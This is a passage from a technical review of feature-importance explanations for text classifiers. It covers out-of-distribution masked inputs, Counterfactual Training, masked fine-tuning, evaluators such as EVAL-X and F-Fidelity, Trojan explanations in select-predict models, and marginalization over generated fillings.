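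According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a causal account covers only half of what an explanation does. Social scientists distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the chain of events behind a behaviour, from social attribution, which assigns beliefs and goals to whoever or whatever produced it. People readily make social attributions. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, participants ascribed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. Similarly, someone who sees highlighted words assumes they were picked for a purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation misaligned when the reader's assumption doesn't match how the system works, even if the causal account is entirely true.

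Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways in which an explanation can carry information people do not expect. In one, a "Trojan explanation", the selector encodes the label in the pattern of the highlight, for example by marking words near the beginning for one class and near the end for another. The predictor can then get the label from the pattern without using the words. To test for such signals in real highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a model's prediction from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On AG News, which has four classes (so chance is 25%), the classifier was right 35 to 42% of the time for three published select-predict systems. On another dataset, Evidence Inference, its accuracy for one of the systems was barely above chance (33.45% against 33.33%). Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that such results don't prove that the predictor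 uses the pattern. Evidence for different classes might tend to occur in different places.

In the other failure, a "dominant selector" in effect makes the decision and then picks words that will lead the predictor to the same answer. Their example is a review by someone who enjoyed a film about the history of Iran but was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and has also learned to imitate human highlights, which would not include such a reason. It passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which returns "negative". The predictor received no other words, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the review would have changed the result.

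Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that a reader might attach to a highlight. They group the first six into two overlapping interpretations, the highlight as evidence and the highlight as a summary:

| Claim about the highlighted text | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 1. It supports the decision | Evidence |
| 2. The system picked it after deciding | Evidence |
| 3. It is enough to reach the decision | Evidence or summary |
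| 4. The system picked it without regard to the decision | Summary |
| 5. The system picked it before deciding | Summary |
| 6. It contains everything that informed the decision | Summary |
| 7. The pattern of marking is enough to reach the decision | Neither (Trojan explanation) |
| 8. It explains nothing | Neither |

A select-predict model cannot guarantee any of the first six claims, because its selector can make a hidden decision. Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, which they call "predict-select-verify". The model first classifies the full text. A selector then looks for a highlight, and a final check confirms that the model makes the same prediction from the highlighted words alone. This guarantees the first three claims, and the selector can no longer influence the prediction because the model has already made it.

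One weakness of the verification step is that it runs the model on a fragment of text. Feng and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer when its question was reduced to the word "did", so "did" would pass the check. As precautions, Jacovi and Goldberg fine-tune the model on both complete and randomly highlighted texts, and they look for highlights that answer a contrastive question. In one example, a model had labelled a business story about Siemens phones as science and technology. It gave the correct label when shown the body without the title, and adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the title brought the error back.

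### The argument, step by step

Hase and colleagues apply the idea of social misalignment to feature importance in general, where there may be no selector at all. Their argument has five steps:

1. People expect a feature-importance explanation to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision.
2. Explanation methods compute importance from the model's outputs on counterfactual inputs, and for a standard model these are usually OOD.
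3. Training data do little to determine a model's outputs on OOD inputs. Those outputs depend heavily on the initial weights, the random seed (which also sets the order of the training examples), the hyperparameters, and the model prior, meaning the tendencies a model has before it learns the task.
4. The explanation therefore partly reflects these factors.
5. People don't expect it to, so the explanation is socially misaligned to the extent that these factors influence it.

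The same reasoning applies to scores such as Sufficiency.

The argument is compatible with the importance scores being correct measurements. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri et al., 2022) divides an explanation into evidence, which is objective information taken from the model, and an interpretation, which gives the evidence a meaning. An importance score can be exactly right as evidence ("confidence falls by 0.08 when this token becomes a MASK") and still mislead someone who interprets it as a report of what the model learned.

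### A classifier of single words

Hase and colleagues illustrate the argument with the single-word sentiment classifier described earlier. The importance of a word $w$ with predicted class $\hat{y}$ is always

$$f(w)_{\hat{y}} - f(\text{MASK})_{\hat{y}} .$$

The fine-tuning data contain examples for $f(w)$ but none for $f(\text{MASK})$. Suppose that two training runs with different seeds produce models that agree on every word in the dictionary. For a lone MASK token, model A returns a 0.50 probability of "positive" and model B returns 0.90. (These figures are invented.)

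| Word | Prediction of both models | Importance in A | Importance in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | positive, 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| good | positive, 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| awful | negative, 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

In model A, "wonderful" and "awful" matter about equally, but in model B, "awful" matters more than ten times as much. This difference comes entirely from $f(\text{MASK})$, not from anything either model learned about the two words.

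The damage is limited even in this example. "Wonderful" scores 0.05 higher than "good" in both models, because the two words share a predicted class and $f(\text{MASK})$ cancels out of the difference. The data may also influence $f(\text{MASK})$ indirectly. If most words in the dictionary were positive, training would probably push the model towards "positive" on any unfamiliar input.

In longer texts, each masked copy of a review has its own output, so errors no longer cancel and can change the ranking of words within one explanation. But a masked review still contains real words whose effects the model has learned, so the training data constrain its output much more than they constrain $f(\text{MASK})$. The single-word classifier shows that the problem can occur, but we can infer little from it about the problem's size in ordinary use.

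### What do readers expect?

Hase and colleagues make an empirical claim about what people expect, but they cite no survey to support it. By "people" they mean the typical person who has heard the standard description of these explanations, that they identify features "important" to a decision. They accept that different groups will interpret this description differently.

Several studies have examined how people read importance highlights. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 150 short review sentences to each of 50 crowd workers. The shade of red on each word supposedly showed its importance to a sentiment classifier, but the researchers had chosen the shades at random. The workers rated one word per sentence from 1 to 7 for its importance "to the model".

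The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But people also gave higher ratings to words in short sentences, to longer words (up to about eight letters) and to words with strong positive or negative sentiment. The effect of sentiment suggests that people were partly rating how much each word would have mattered to them. One worker gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

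Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar study with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. They found that the shade of a neighbouring word also affects how people interpret a word's shade, and that the effect depends on whether the two words form a phrase, as in "New York". They describe their study as only a "proof of existence", because it covers one language and one style of display.

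Both studies measured how much importance people perceive, but neither measured what people think the importance is about, which the argument depends on. An interview study in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) comes closer. Nine people without training in machine learning looked at explanations of a credit decision and talked through their reasoning. All nine correctly identified which features had mattered most, but four also used the scores to infer what would happen if a feature changed, which the scores don't show. One reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and the applicant should raise them.

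The same nine people also saw curves showing how one applicant's score would change with each feature. All of them assumed the trends would hold for other applicants, because they thought the model applied the same patterns to everyone. This fits the idea that people take an explanation to describe something the model has learned, though the sample was very small and the curves are a different type of explanation. In *CoAX* (2026), a study of how lay users reason with importance scores, some participants similarly looked for patterns in the scores alone and ignored the values of the features.

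None of these studies asked whether readers expect the random seed to influence an explanation. Probably few do, since most people have never heard of a random seed. The claim that readers expect a report of what the model learned from data is less certain. Some readers in these studies seem to want advice on what to change, and others seem to consult their own opinion. Experts' expectations may vary just as much. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners' expectations of feature importance didn't consistently match the assumptions of the methods.

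### Do seeds matter more on OOD inputs?

There is good evidence that random seeds can have large effects on a model's predictions for OOD inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data for judging whether one sentence entails another. On ordinary test sentences, accuracy varied only from 83.6 to 84.8%. They then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to expose superficial strategies. On pairs that required recognising, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2%. The 100 models differed only in the initial weights of the final classification layer and in the random batching of the training data, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023).

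However, these sentences are grammatical rather than masked, and the study didn't involve explanations. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) compared explanations in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the initial weights of the layers on top of a pretrained language model, using four language models and four datasets. For texts on which both classifiers agreed, they measured overlap by taking the top 25% of words in each explanation and dividing the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one. If two explanations of the twenty-word review shared four of their top five words, the overlap would be 4/6, or 67%. Two random rankings would overlap by about 14%.

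They also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose top layers had random weights. The averages over all sixteen combinations were:

| Explanation method | Overlap between two seeds (%) | Overlap with the partly random copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

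The overlap between seeds is well below 100% for every method, which supports the general worry that explanations depend on the seed. It gives less support to the claim that OOD inputs cause this dependence. The plain gradient uses only the original text, and SHAP uses many texts with missing words, yet the two vary about equally between seeds.

The comparison isn't clean, because the plain gradient's explanations agree just as well with those from a partly random copy. Their stability may therefore come from the pretrained language model that the classifiers share. For SHAP, the overlap falls from 65% to 29%, so its explanations evidently depend heavily on what the top layers learned, despite the altered inputs. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the argument, in which chance effects of initialization dominate.

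Other work confirms that explanations can vary without any OOD inputs. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two networks can agree on the label of every input and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models per task with different seeds and explained their predictions with a method that traces the output back through the network and removes no words. When every text in one class contained "John" and every text in the other contained "James", the explanations from different seeds agreed almost perfectly. When they replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the average correlation for that class fell to about 0.7, because no word in those texts indicates the class and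 each model distributes importance across the words differently.

The type of model may affect explanations more than the random seed does. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) attributes disagreement between the explanations of equally accurate models mainly to whether the models are tree-based, linear or neural, rather than to training noise. It also found substantial disagreement among neural networks, which its theory doesn't explain. Hase and colleagues include the choice of model type in the prior, so this result supports their claim that a designer's choices affect explanations, but again it doesn't isolate the effect of OOD inputs.

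Seeds are also difficult to use as evidence because different seeds can lead models to learn different strategies. In the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, the successful models relied on syntax and the failing ones on something closer to a list of the words present. Faithful explanations of two such models *should* differ. Variation between seeds therefore counts as misalignment only when it comes from outputs that training left undetermined, as with $f(\text{MASK})$.

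A direct test would compare how well explanations agree across seeds for standard models and for models trained on incomplete inputs. If OOD inputs cause much of the variation between seeds, agreement should be clearly higher in the second group. Hase and colleagues trained ten models of each kind per dataset, but they report the explanations' scores, not how well the explanations agree. The large differences in score show that training on incomplete inputs changes the results, but not how much of the change is due to seeds. Hase and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that such training eliminates the influence of the seed and the prior, and they leave the question to future work.

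### Auditing a deployed model

Someone who audits a model already in use may not share the expectation that the argument starts from, because an auditor is concerned with one model and one set of weights. If an accident of initialization makes that model treat blank fields in a medical record as a sign of good health, patients with incomplete records will be affected whether or not the model learned this from data. The tests by McCoy and colleagues also show that OOD inputs can reveal a flawed strategy that ordinary test accuracy does not. Jacovi and Goldberg count debugging among the legitimate uses of a highlight, and they cite Feng and colleagues' reduced questions as a successful example.

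Hase and colleagues argue that people who want explanations to reflect what a model has learned from the data should prefer models trained on incomplete inputs. That condition leaves room for an auditor who instead wants to know how an existing model handles incomplete inputs, since retraining would replace the model under investigation. The auditor can study this by testing the model on the kinds of incomplete record that occur in practice. But a feature-importance explanation is supposed to answer a separate question, such as why the model classified a particular complete record as low-risk, and it can mislead an auditor about that as easily as anyone else.

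Social misalignment is a mismatch between an explanation and its reader, so in principle one could also correct the reader. Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that extra information isn't enough to do this. Their interviewees mostly kept their mistaken inferences after seeing two further types of explanation alongside the first. In an online study with 316 people, the researchers used a chatbot that pointed out when an explanation couldn't support an inference, explained why, and then supplied one that could. People became significantly better at recognising unsupported inferences. The study didn't test warnings about seeds or OOD inputs, which would be harder to act on because readers would learn that a score may be unreliable, but not which scores or by how much.

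## Training the model on incomplete inputs

If incomplete inputs cause trouble because a model never met any in training, an obvious remedy is to put some into the training data. Hase and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Training. It differs from ordinary fine-tuning only in how it builds each batch, the small group of examples from which the model learns at one step:

1. Take a batch of complete texts with their labels.
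2. For each text, draw the share of tokens to keep at random from 5, 10, 20 and 50%.
3. Pick that many tokens at random and apply the Replace function to all the others.
4. Give this incomplete copy the same label as the original.
5. Train on the originals and the copies together, which doubles the size of the batch.

A copy of the twenty-word film review keeps one, two, four or ten words. At one step the model might learn from the word "wonderful" and at another from "plot" and "old", with the label "positive" each time.

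Hase and colleagues use these four shares for Sufficiency. The shares suit Comprehensiveness less well, because it keeps 95, 90, 80 or 50% of the tokens, and only 50% occurs in training. For the other three, the model has to interpolate between the half-empty and complete texts it was trained on.

The masks are random because real explanations take too much compute. If one explanation takes 1,000 forward passes, computing one for every training text multiplies the compute needed for training by up to a thousand.

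### Why the label can stay the same

The supplement to the paper by Hase and colleagues defends training a model to label a review positive when only "plot" and "old" are visible, although this looks like wrongly teaching it that those words make a review positive. The supplement points out that the model can detect that words are missing. Because of the loss function, the model's best prediction uses the visible words and allows for what the hidden words might have been.

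Let $x_e$ be the tokens that a mask $e$ leaves visible, and let $q$ be the model's output. Consider all the training copies that have the same mask and the same visible tokens. They come from different texts, so their labels differ. The average cross-entropy loss on these copies is

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x_e, e)\,\ln q(y \mid x_e, e) \;=\; H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ doesn't depend on the model, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only when $q = p$. So the loss is lowest when the model outputs $p(y \mid x_e, e)$, the true frequency of each label among such copies. If the mask was chosen without regard to the text or its label, then knowing which positions are hidden adds no information about the label, and

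$$p(y \mid x_e, e) = p(y \mid x_e).$$

For example, suppose a random mask leaves only "acting" visible, and 60% of the reviews with "acting" in that position are positive. Then 60% of the copies that look like this have the label "positive". Many of these labels don't fit the visible word, but their proportions are right, so the loss is lowest when the model outputs 0.60.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves the result for masks that keep each feature with probability one half, which makes all subsets equally likely. The argument extends to any mask that is independent of the input's content and can produce every subset. It also assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. A real network is trained on a tiny fraction of the possible masks and has to generalise to the rest.

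The derivation also applies to the single-word sentiment classifier from the previous section, where $f(\text{MASK})$ was 0.50 in one model and 0.90 in the other. Suppose that 60% of the dictionary's words are positive and that training sometimes hides the only word. Both models would then learn to output about 0.60 for a lone MASK token. The importance of "wonderful" would be about 0.38 in both, and it would measure how much seeing the word raises the prediction above the base rate of positive words.

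### What the training changed

To test Counterfactual Training, Hase and colleagues fine-tuned ten BERT models on SNLI for each of four Replace functions, leaving out marginalization because it is too slow to use in training. They then repeated the random-removal test they had run on the Standard models, and accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher. Because Counterfactual Training doubles the batch, they trained these models for ten epochs (passes through the data) and the Standard models for twenty, so the extra accuracy doesn't come from more training inputs.

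The differences between the Replace functions almost disappeared. They single out one as still significant, a gap of 2.23 points between the attention mask and the zero vector with 80% of the tokens removed. They therefore recommend slicing tokens out as a third option for models with this training, alongside the attention mask and the MASK token. But each function did well in models trained with it, which is no evidence that training with one function prepares a model for another. The results for the audio classifiers described earlier suggest that training with one mostly doesn't carry over to others.

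Counterfactual Training has a small cost in accuracy on complete texts:

| Dataset | Standard model (%) | Counterfactual Training (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.66 | 89.72 | +0.06 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 | 73.76 | −0.40 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 | 92.43 | −0.46 |
| SNLI | 85.84 | 85.08 | −0.76 |
| MultiRC | 68.96 | 67.76 | −1.20 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 | 57.35 | −1.46 |

The average loss is 0.7 points. Hase and colleagues call the gap small but consistent. That is probably fair, though the evidence is weak. Each figure comes from the best of ten models, and the two 95% confidence intervals overlap on every dataset. If the training had no effect, losses on at least five of the six datasets would occur about 11% of the time.

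### When the mask depends on the text

The equation $p(y \mid x_e, e) = p(y \mid x_e)$ fails for masks chosen by an explanation method, because the method uses the text, and usually the predicted class, to select what to keep. Suppose it keeps "acting" in positive reviews and "plot" in negative ones. Every copy that shows only "acting" then has the label "positive", so a model trained on these copies should predict "positive" with probability 1.00, even though the word alone justifies only 0.60. The other 0.40 comes from the method's choice of this word.

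Jethani and colleagues found an extreme case in L2X, a select-predict system that trains its selector and predictor together. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. One pixel doesn't contain that much information about a digit. The selector was in effect classifying the digit and encoding the result in the position of the pixel it selected, which is the "Trojan explanation" that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to a network trained on random masks, its accuracy was 11.4%, barely better than guessing among ten digits. They also proved that one selected feature is enough for such a code when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes.

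An exact match between training and testing would require training on the masks that explanation methods produce. Hase and colleagues tried training on real explanations, for instance by using them only in the last epoch, but gave it up. The supplement lists three obstacles. First, the explanations can change with every update of the model, so the masks needed for training change too. Second, the experiments still took a lot of computation, and they tied the researchers to one checkpoint (a saved state of the model), which might not be the most accurate. Third, the Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness of models trained this way were sometimes close to those of Standard models, which Hase and colleagues took as a sign that the resulting models were less robust than those trained on random masks.

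They present random masks as a substitute for real explanations, to be improved on when explanations take less compute. But random masks avoid a problem with real explanations. By the argument above, a model trained on real explanations would learn to exploit the choice of mask, so its confidence in "acting" would reflect the explanation method as well as the word.

Training on random masks still leaves a practical gap. The right answer for a subset of words is the same whether chance or a search algorithm picked it, but the network has been trained more on the subsets that chance usually produces. When a random mask leaves two words of the review visible, they are "wonderful" and "loved" only once in 190 times. A search algorithm seeks out such unusual pairs, and among them it favours the ones on which the network is most confident, whether or not the network is right.

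### Retraining and separate evaluators

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, chooses masks in the opposite way. To evaluate an explanation method, they use it to rank the pixels in every image, remove the top-ranked ones from the training and test sets, and train a new network on what is left. A larger drop in the new network's accuracy indicates a better explanation method. Each method compared requires training new networks.

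ROAR therefore tests the new networks. As with the retrained linear model described earlier, its scores don't show which features the original network used. It also can't score a single explanation of a single prediction. The masks depend on each input's content, so the new network may predict the class from the pattern of masked features. Accuracy then stays high, which makes a good explanation method look bad.

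Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, which trains a single evaluator on randomly masked inputs and uses it to judge every explanation. The network that exposed L2X was an evaluator of this kind. To check how closely the evaluator approximates the ideal $p(y \mid x_e)$, they used three synthetic datasets with eleven features, few enough to train a separate model on each of the 2,048 feature subsets. The evaluator's AUROC, which measures how well a model separates two classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was at most 0.027 lower than that of the separate models. The two approaches also ranked four selection methods in nearly the same order.

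EVAL-X examines a separately trained evaluator, and through it the relation between features and labels in the data. That may suit someone who wants to know what a disease looks like on an X-ray. But if a hospital's classifier relies on a scanner's label in the corner of the image, the evaluator might not. Hase and colleagues therefore object that EVAL-X's scores may not reflect faithfulness to the original model.

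In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) look for the smallest set of earlier words that leads a language model to predict the same next word. They fine-tune the model they want to explain, then explain the fine-tuned model. Hase and colleagues regard this as an independently developed equivalent of Counterfactual Training with an attention mask.

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, illustrates the problem. When the only visible word is "the", anywhere except at the start, GPT-2's top prediction for the next word is another "the". Fine-tuning the model with some of the words hidden fixed this.

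Vafa and colleagues also built an artificial language in which the right answer is known. Each sequence has seventeen random binary digits, an equals sign, and the majority digit. A model that sees only three of the seventeen digits, all of them 1s, should predict a final 1 with a probability of about 0.79, the chance that at least six of the fourteen hidden digits are also 1s. They trained one model normally and another with digits hidden. Both did equally well on complete sequences, but only the model trained with hidden digits became less confident when it could see few digits.

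EVAL-X hides each word with probability one half, so nearly all its masks hide about half the words. For a twenty-word text, only about one mask in 5,000 leaves two words or fewer, though explanations are often that short. Vafa and colleagues noticed this problem and varied the number of visible words instead. They report no loss of performance on complete texts, and they needed only one graphics processor to fine-tune GPT-2 Large.

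### Masked fine-tuning and a test of the selected masks

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) is the most thorough study of the approach for text classifiers. Models such as RoBERTa are pretrained with 12 or 15% of tokens masked, while removal tests mask up to 100%. Fine-tuning on complete texts is also likely to make a model lose what it learned about MASK tokens.

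Their remedy, masked fine-tuning, leaves half of each batch complete. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. They also duplicate the validation set (the data used to decide when to stop training), leaving one copy complete and masking the other. The continuous range of rates covers the lightly masked texts that Comprehensiveness uses, which the four fixed shares of Hase and colleagues miss.

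Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, with five random seeds each. Average accuracy on complete texts did not fall, and on some datasets it rose, perhaps because masking discourages overfitting. Half of each batch had to stay complete, because models trained only on masked texts lost accuracy and often failed to converge. With half the batch complete, only the larger RoBERTa had convergence problems, and only on two sets of synthetic reasoning puzzles, where up to three of the five runs were unstable. Madsen and colleagues think better training settings would fix this. Masked fine-tuning also needed roughly twice as many epochs as ordinary fine-tuning.

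It's unclear why they found no average loss when Hase and colleagues found a loss of 0.7 points. The two studies used different models, datasets, masking rates and training lengths, and neither compared the two recipes under the same conditions.

The first check was to mask the entire text. Only its length remains, so a sensible model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with plain fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, while models with masked fine-tuning reached it, as the derivation predicts.

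That check says little about the masks that explanation methods choose, so Madsen and colleagues added a statistical test called MaSF, which Matan and colleagues had developed for images. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on validation texts with random masks, and record how the values of its internal activations are distributed.
2. Mask the test texts as an explanation method directs. Madsen and colleagues mask the most important tokens (10%, say), recompute the importances on the masked text, mask the next 10%, and so on.
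3. For each activation on a test text, compute a p-value, which is small if the value would be unusual among the recorded ones.
4. Combine these into one p-value per text, and then into one for the whole test set.

The null hypothesis is that the masked texts are in-distribution, and a combined p-value below 0.05 counts against it. With masked fine-tuning, the texts passed this test almost everywhere, whichever explanation method chose the masks, but with plain fine-tuning they did not pass consistently. The only failures with masked fine-tuning were on a few datasets at 100% masking. Madsen and colleagues consider these false alarms, because accuracy at that level was as good as it should be and the recorded distributions contain few fully masked texts.

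Madsen and colleagues point out that failing to reject a null hypothesis doesn't prove it. The masked texts may be in-distribution, or the test may be too weak to detect that they aren't. But the same test did reject the null hypothesis for models with ordinary fine-tuning, so it can detect a large shift.

The test would probably miss a small shift that affects every text. Its last step uses Simes's method, which sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest and takes the minimum of $n\,p_{(i)}/i$. Suppose each of 1,000 texts had a p-value of 0.3. If the texts were independent and in-distribution, this would be close to impossible, since their p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Simes's method would still return 0.3, and the test set would pass.

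MaSF also tests only whether activations are typical, not whether the prediction is right. A model could have typical activations on a two-word text and still make a prediction with far too much confidence, so Madsen and colleagues say the test needs to be interpreted together with accuracy. But when an explanation has chosen the masks, there is no known accuracy to compare with, except when everything is masked.

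So the test narrows the gap between random and selected masks without closing it, but it still does more than the earlier studies did. Hase and colleagues measured robustness only on random masks, although they went on to study explanations found by search.

### Fine-tuning a copy, or training a model to explain itself

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original model and fine-tunes a surrogate on random masks that hide at most a fixed share $\beta$ of the input. It never removes more than that share when evaluating an explanation. For example, if $\beta$ is 10%, which amounts to two words of the review, and an explanation marks four words as important, the method removes a random two of the four and averages the results over repeated draws. The number of missing words then stays within the range used to train the surrogate, though the choice of words still depends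 on the explanation.

To test the evaluation itself, they needed explanations whose ranking they already knew. They made six versions of a good explanation, from best to worst, by replacing more and more of it with random noise. In the table, −1 means that an evaluation that removes the important pixels ranked all six correctly, and +1 means that it ranked them in reverse. The network is a ResNet, and SmoothGrad Squared and Grad-CAM are two gradient-based explanation methods.

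| Explanation and dataset | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Partial removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| SmoothGrad Squared, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR did very badly with Grad-CAM, and on CIFAR-100 it almost reversed the true order. Removing fewer pixels was enough to recover the true order in three of the four rows, and fine-tuning made a difference only in the other one. On SST-2, with an older type of text model, even ordinary removal recovered the order perfectly. The case for fine-tuning a surrogate is therefore stronger for images than for text. The scores apply to the surrogate rather than the original model. Because the surrogate starts from the original model's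 weights, it is probably closer to the original than an EVAL-X evaluator is, but how close has to be measured.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, object that random masking leaves it unclear which features to hide and how many, and may harm accuracy by hiding critical ones. They train a network to choose for itself. It has two outputs, the prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. The network then runs a second time with all the other features replaced. Training minimises

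$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}},$$

where the first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises a second run that disagrees with the first, and the third penalises long explanations. Training costs at least twice as much as usual, but the explanation then comes with the prediction, in about a thousandth of a second for a text. The search methods that Bassan and colleagues ran on Standard models took between 15 and 161 seconds.

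With BERT as the model and MASK tokens as the filler, the explanations kept 29% of the tokens on IMDB film reviews and 39% on SNLI, and the model made the same prediction on the second run in 98% and 96% of cases. Accuracy fell by less than a point on both datasets, but by 4.7 points on ImageNet. On SNLI it fell by 0.32 or 0.61 points, depending on the filler, compared with 0.76 for the random masks of Hase and colleagues. Because the experiments had different set-ups, this difference is too small to show that choosing the masks protects accuracy. Hiding critical words has a purpose in random masking, because it teaches the model how uncertain to be without them.

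A bigger worry is that this arrangement resembles L2X. The network selects features and then learns to classify its own selection, so it could develop a code. On MNIST, when random values filled the unselected pixels, explanations containing 0.65% of the image, or about five of its 784 pixels, preserved the prediction 99% of the time. Five pixels seem very little evidence for identifying a digit. These results don't prove that there is a code, but the faithfulness score can't rule one out, because a code would also preserve the prediction. Jethani and colleagues avoid the problem in REAL-X, their self-explaining system, by training the predictor only on random masks. On MNIST, the independent evaluator classified 86.7% of digits correctly from the pixels REAL-X selected.

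### Whether this explains the right model

The main objection to all of these methods is that they explain a different model from the one somebody asked about. Even models with similar accuracy can make different predictions. On SNLI, the Standard model of Hase and colleagues was right 85.84% of the time, and its counterpart trained on incomplete inputs was right 85.08% of the time. Two models with these scores could disagree on as many as 29% of the texts, if they never made a mistake on the same one.

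Even where a Standard model and a model trained on masked texts agree, they may rely on different words. A Standard model can learn to recognise positive reviews from "loved" and ignore "wonderful" when the two tend to occur together. Training with "loved" often hidden encourages a model to learn both. The training that makes explanations more trustworthy may therefore also change which words they should identify as important. The differences in score noted earlier are consistent with this, though they could also come from the Standard models' erratic behaviour on masked texts.

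Deploying the new model avoids the problem of explaining a different model from the one in use. Madsen and colleagues require the tested model to be the deployed one, and Vafa and colleagues likewise explain the model they fine-tuned. If masked fine-tuning lowers accuracy by at most a point or so, a developer who has yet to train a classifier has little reason to prefer the Standard version. This would not work for ROAR, because nobody would deploy a network trained on images without their most informative pixels. An EVAL-X evaluator could in principle be deployed, but its training includes almost no complete inputs, and Madsen and colleagues found that training only on masked texts lowers accuracy.

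Deploying a model trained on incomplete inputs doesn't help explain decisions that a Standard model has already made. If a bank's classifier turned down an applicant last year, the applicant can reasonably ask which parts of the application counted against them. A replacement trained on incomplete applications can explain how it would decide the same case today, but even if it reaches the same decision, its reasons may differ from those of the original classifier.

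## Filling the gap with plausible content

Explaining a decision that a bank's classifier made last year requires a method that works on that classifier as it is. One option is to use a generative model to replace the removed features with content that is likely given the rest of the input. The classifier then receives a complete text or image instead of a row of MASK tokens or a black square.

### Averaging over possible fillings

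A single filling would be arbitrary, because any word put in the gap brings its own meaning with it. Marginalization avoids this by averaging the classifier's predictions over all possible fillings. If $x_e$ is the visible part of the input, $\tilde x$ a filling and $p_G$ the generative model's probability for that filling, the result is

$$\hat p(y \mid x_e) = \sum_{\tilde x} p_G(\tilde x \mid x_e)\, f(x_e, \tilde x)_y .$$

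Suppose the generative model fills "I ___ every single minute" in the film review with "enjoyed" (probability 0.50), "loved" (0.40) or "hated" (0.10), and the classifier gives these versions probabilities of "positive" of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30. The weighted average is 0.84, so hiding "loved" lowers the probability by 0.06, compared with 0.08 for deleting it.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) applied this to text in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. They hide one token, use BERT to assign a probability to each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary, and run the classifier on the candidates. Skipping candidates with a probability below 1 in 100,000 left an average of 791 per gap, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with those computed from all the candidates. A cutoff of 1 in 1,000 left 33 candidates and gave a correlation of 0.993.

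One of their examples is "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a blank padding token lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. With marginalization, filling the gap with "not" lowers the prediction to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it lowers the average by only about 0.001.

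The same thing happened across 500 explanations of film-review predictions. Words that people had tagged as neutral received an average score of 0.175 (in log-odds) when the method replaced tokens with zeros, and 0.053 when it used marginalization. The lower score makes the explanations more plausible, but it's weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a classifier may actually rely on neutral words. Kim and colleagues found one that misjudged two reviews because of the words "add" and "included". Marginalization also did slightly better than zeros in a removal test (0.497 against 0.528, where lower is better), but the test filled gaps with samples from BERT, which may have favoured marginalization because it does the same.

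With two gaps there are over 900 million pairs of tokens, and with eighteen the sum is hopeless. The practical alternative is to draw $m$ fillings from the generative model and average the predictions:

$$\hat p(y \mid x_e) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x_e, \tilde x^{(j)})_y , \qquad \tilde x^{(j)} \sim p_G(\tilde x \mid x_e).$$

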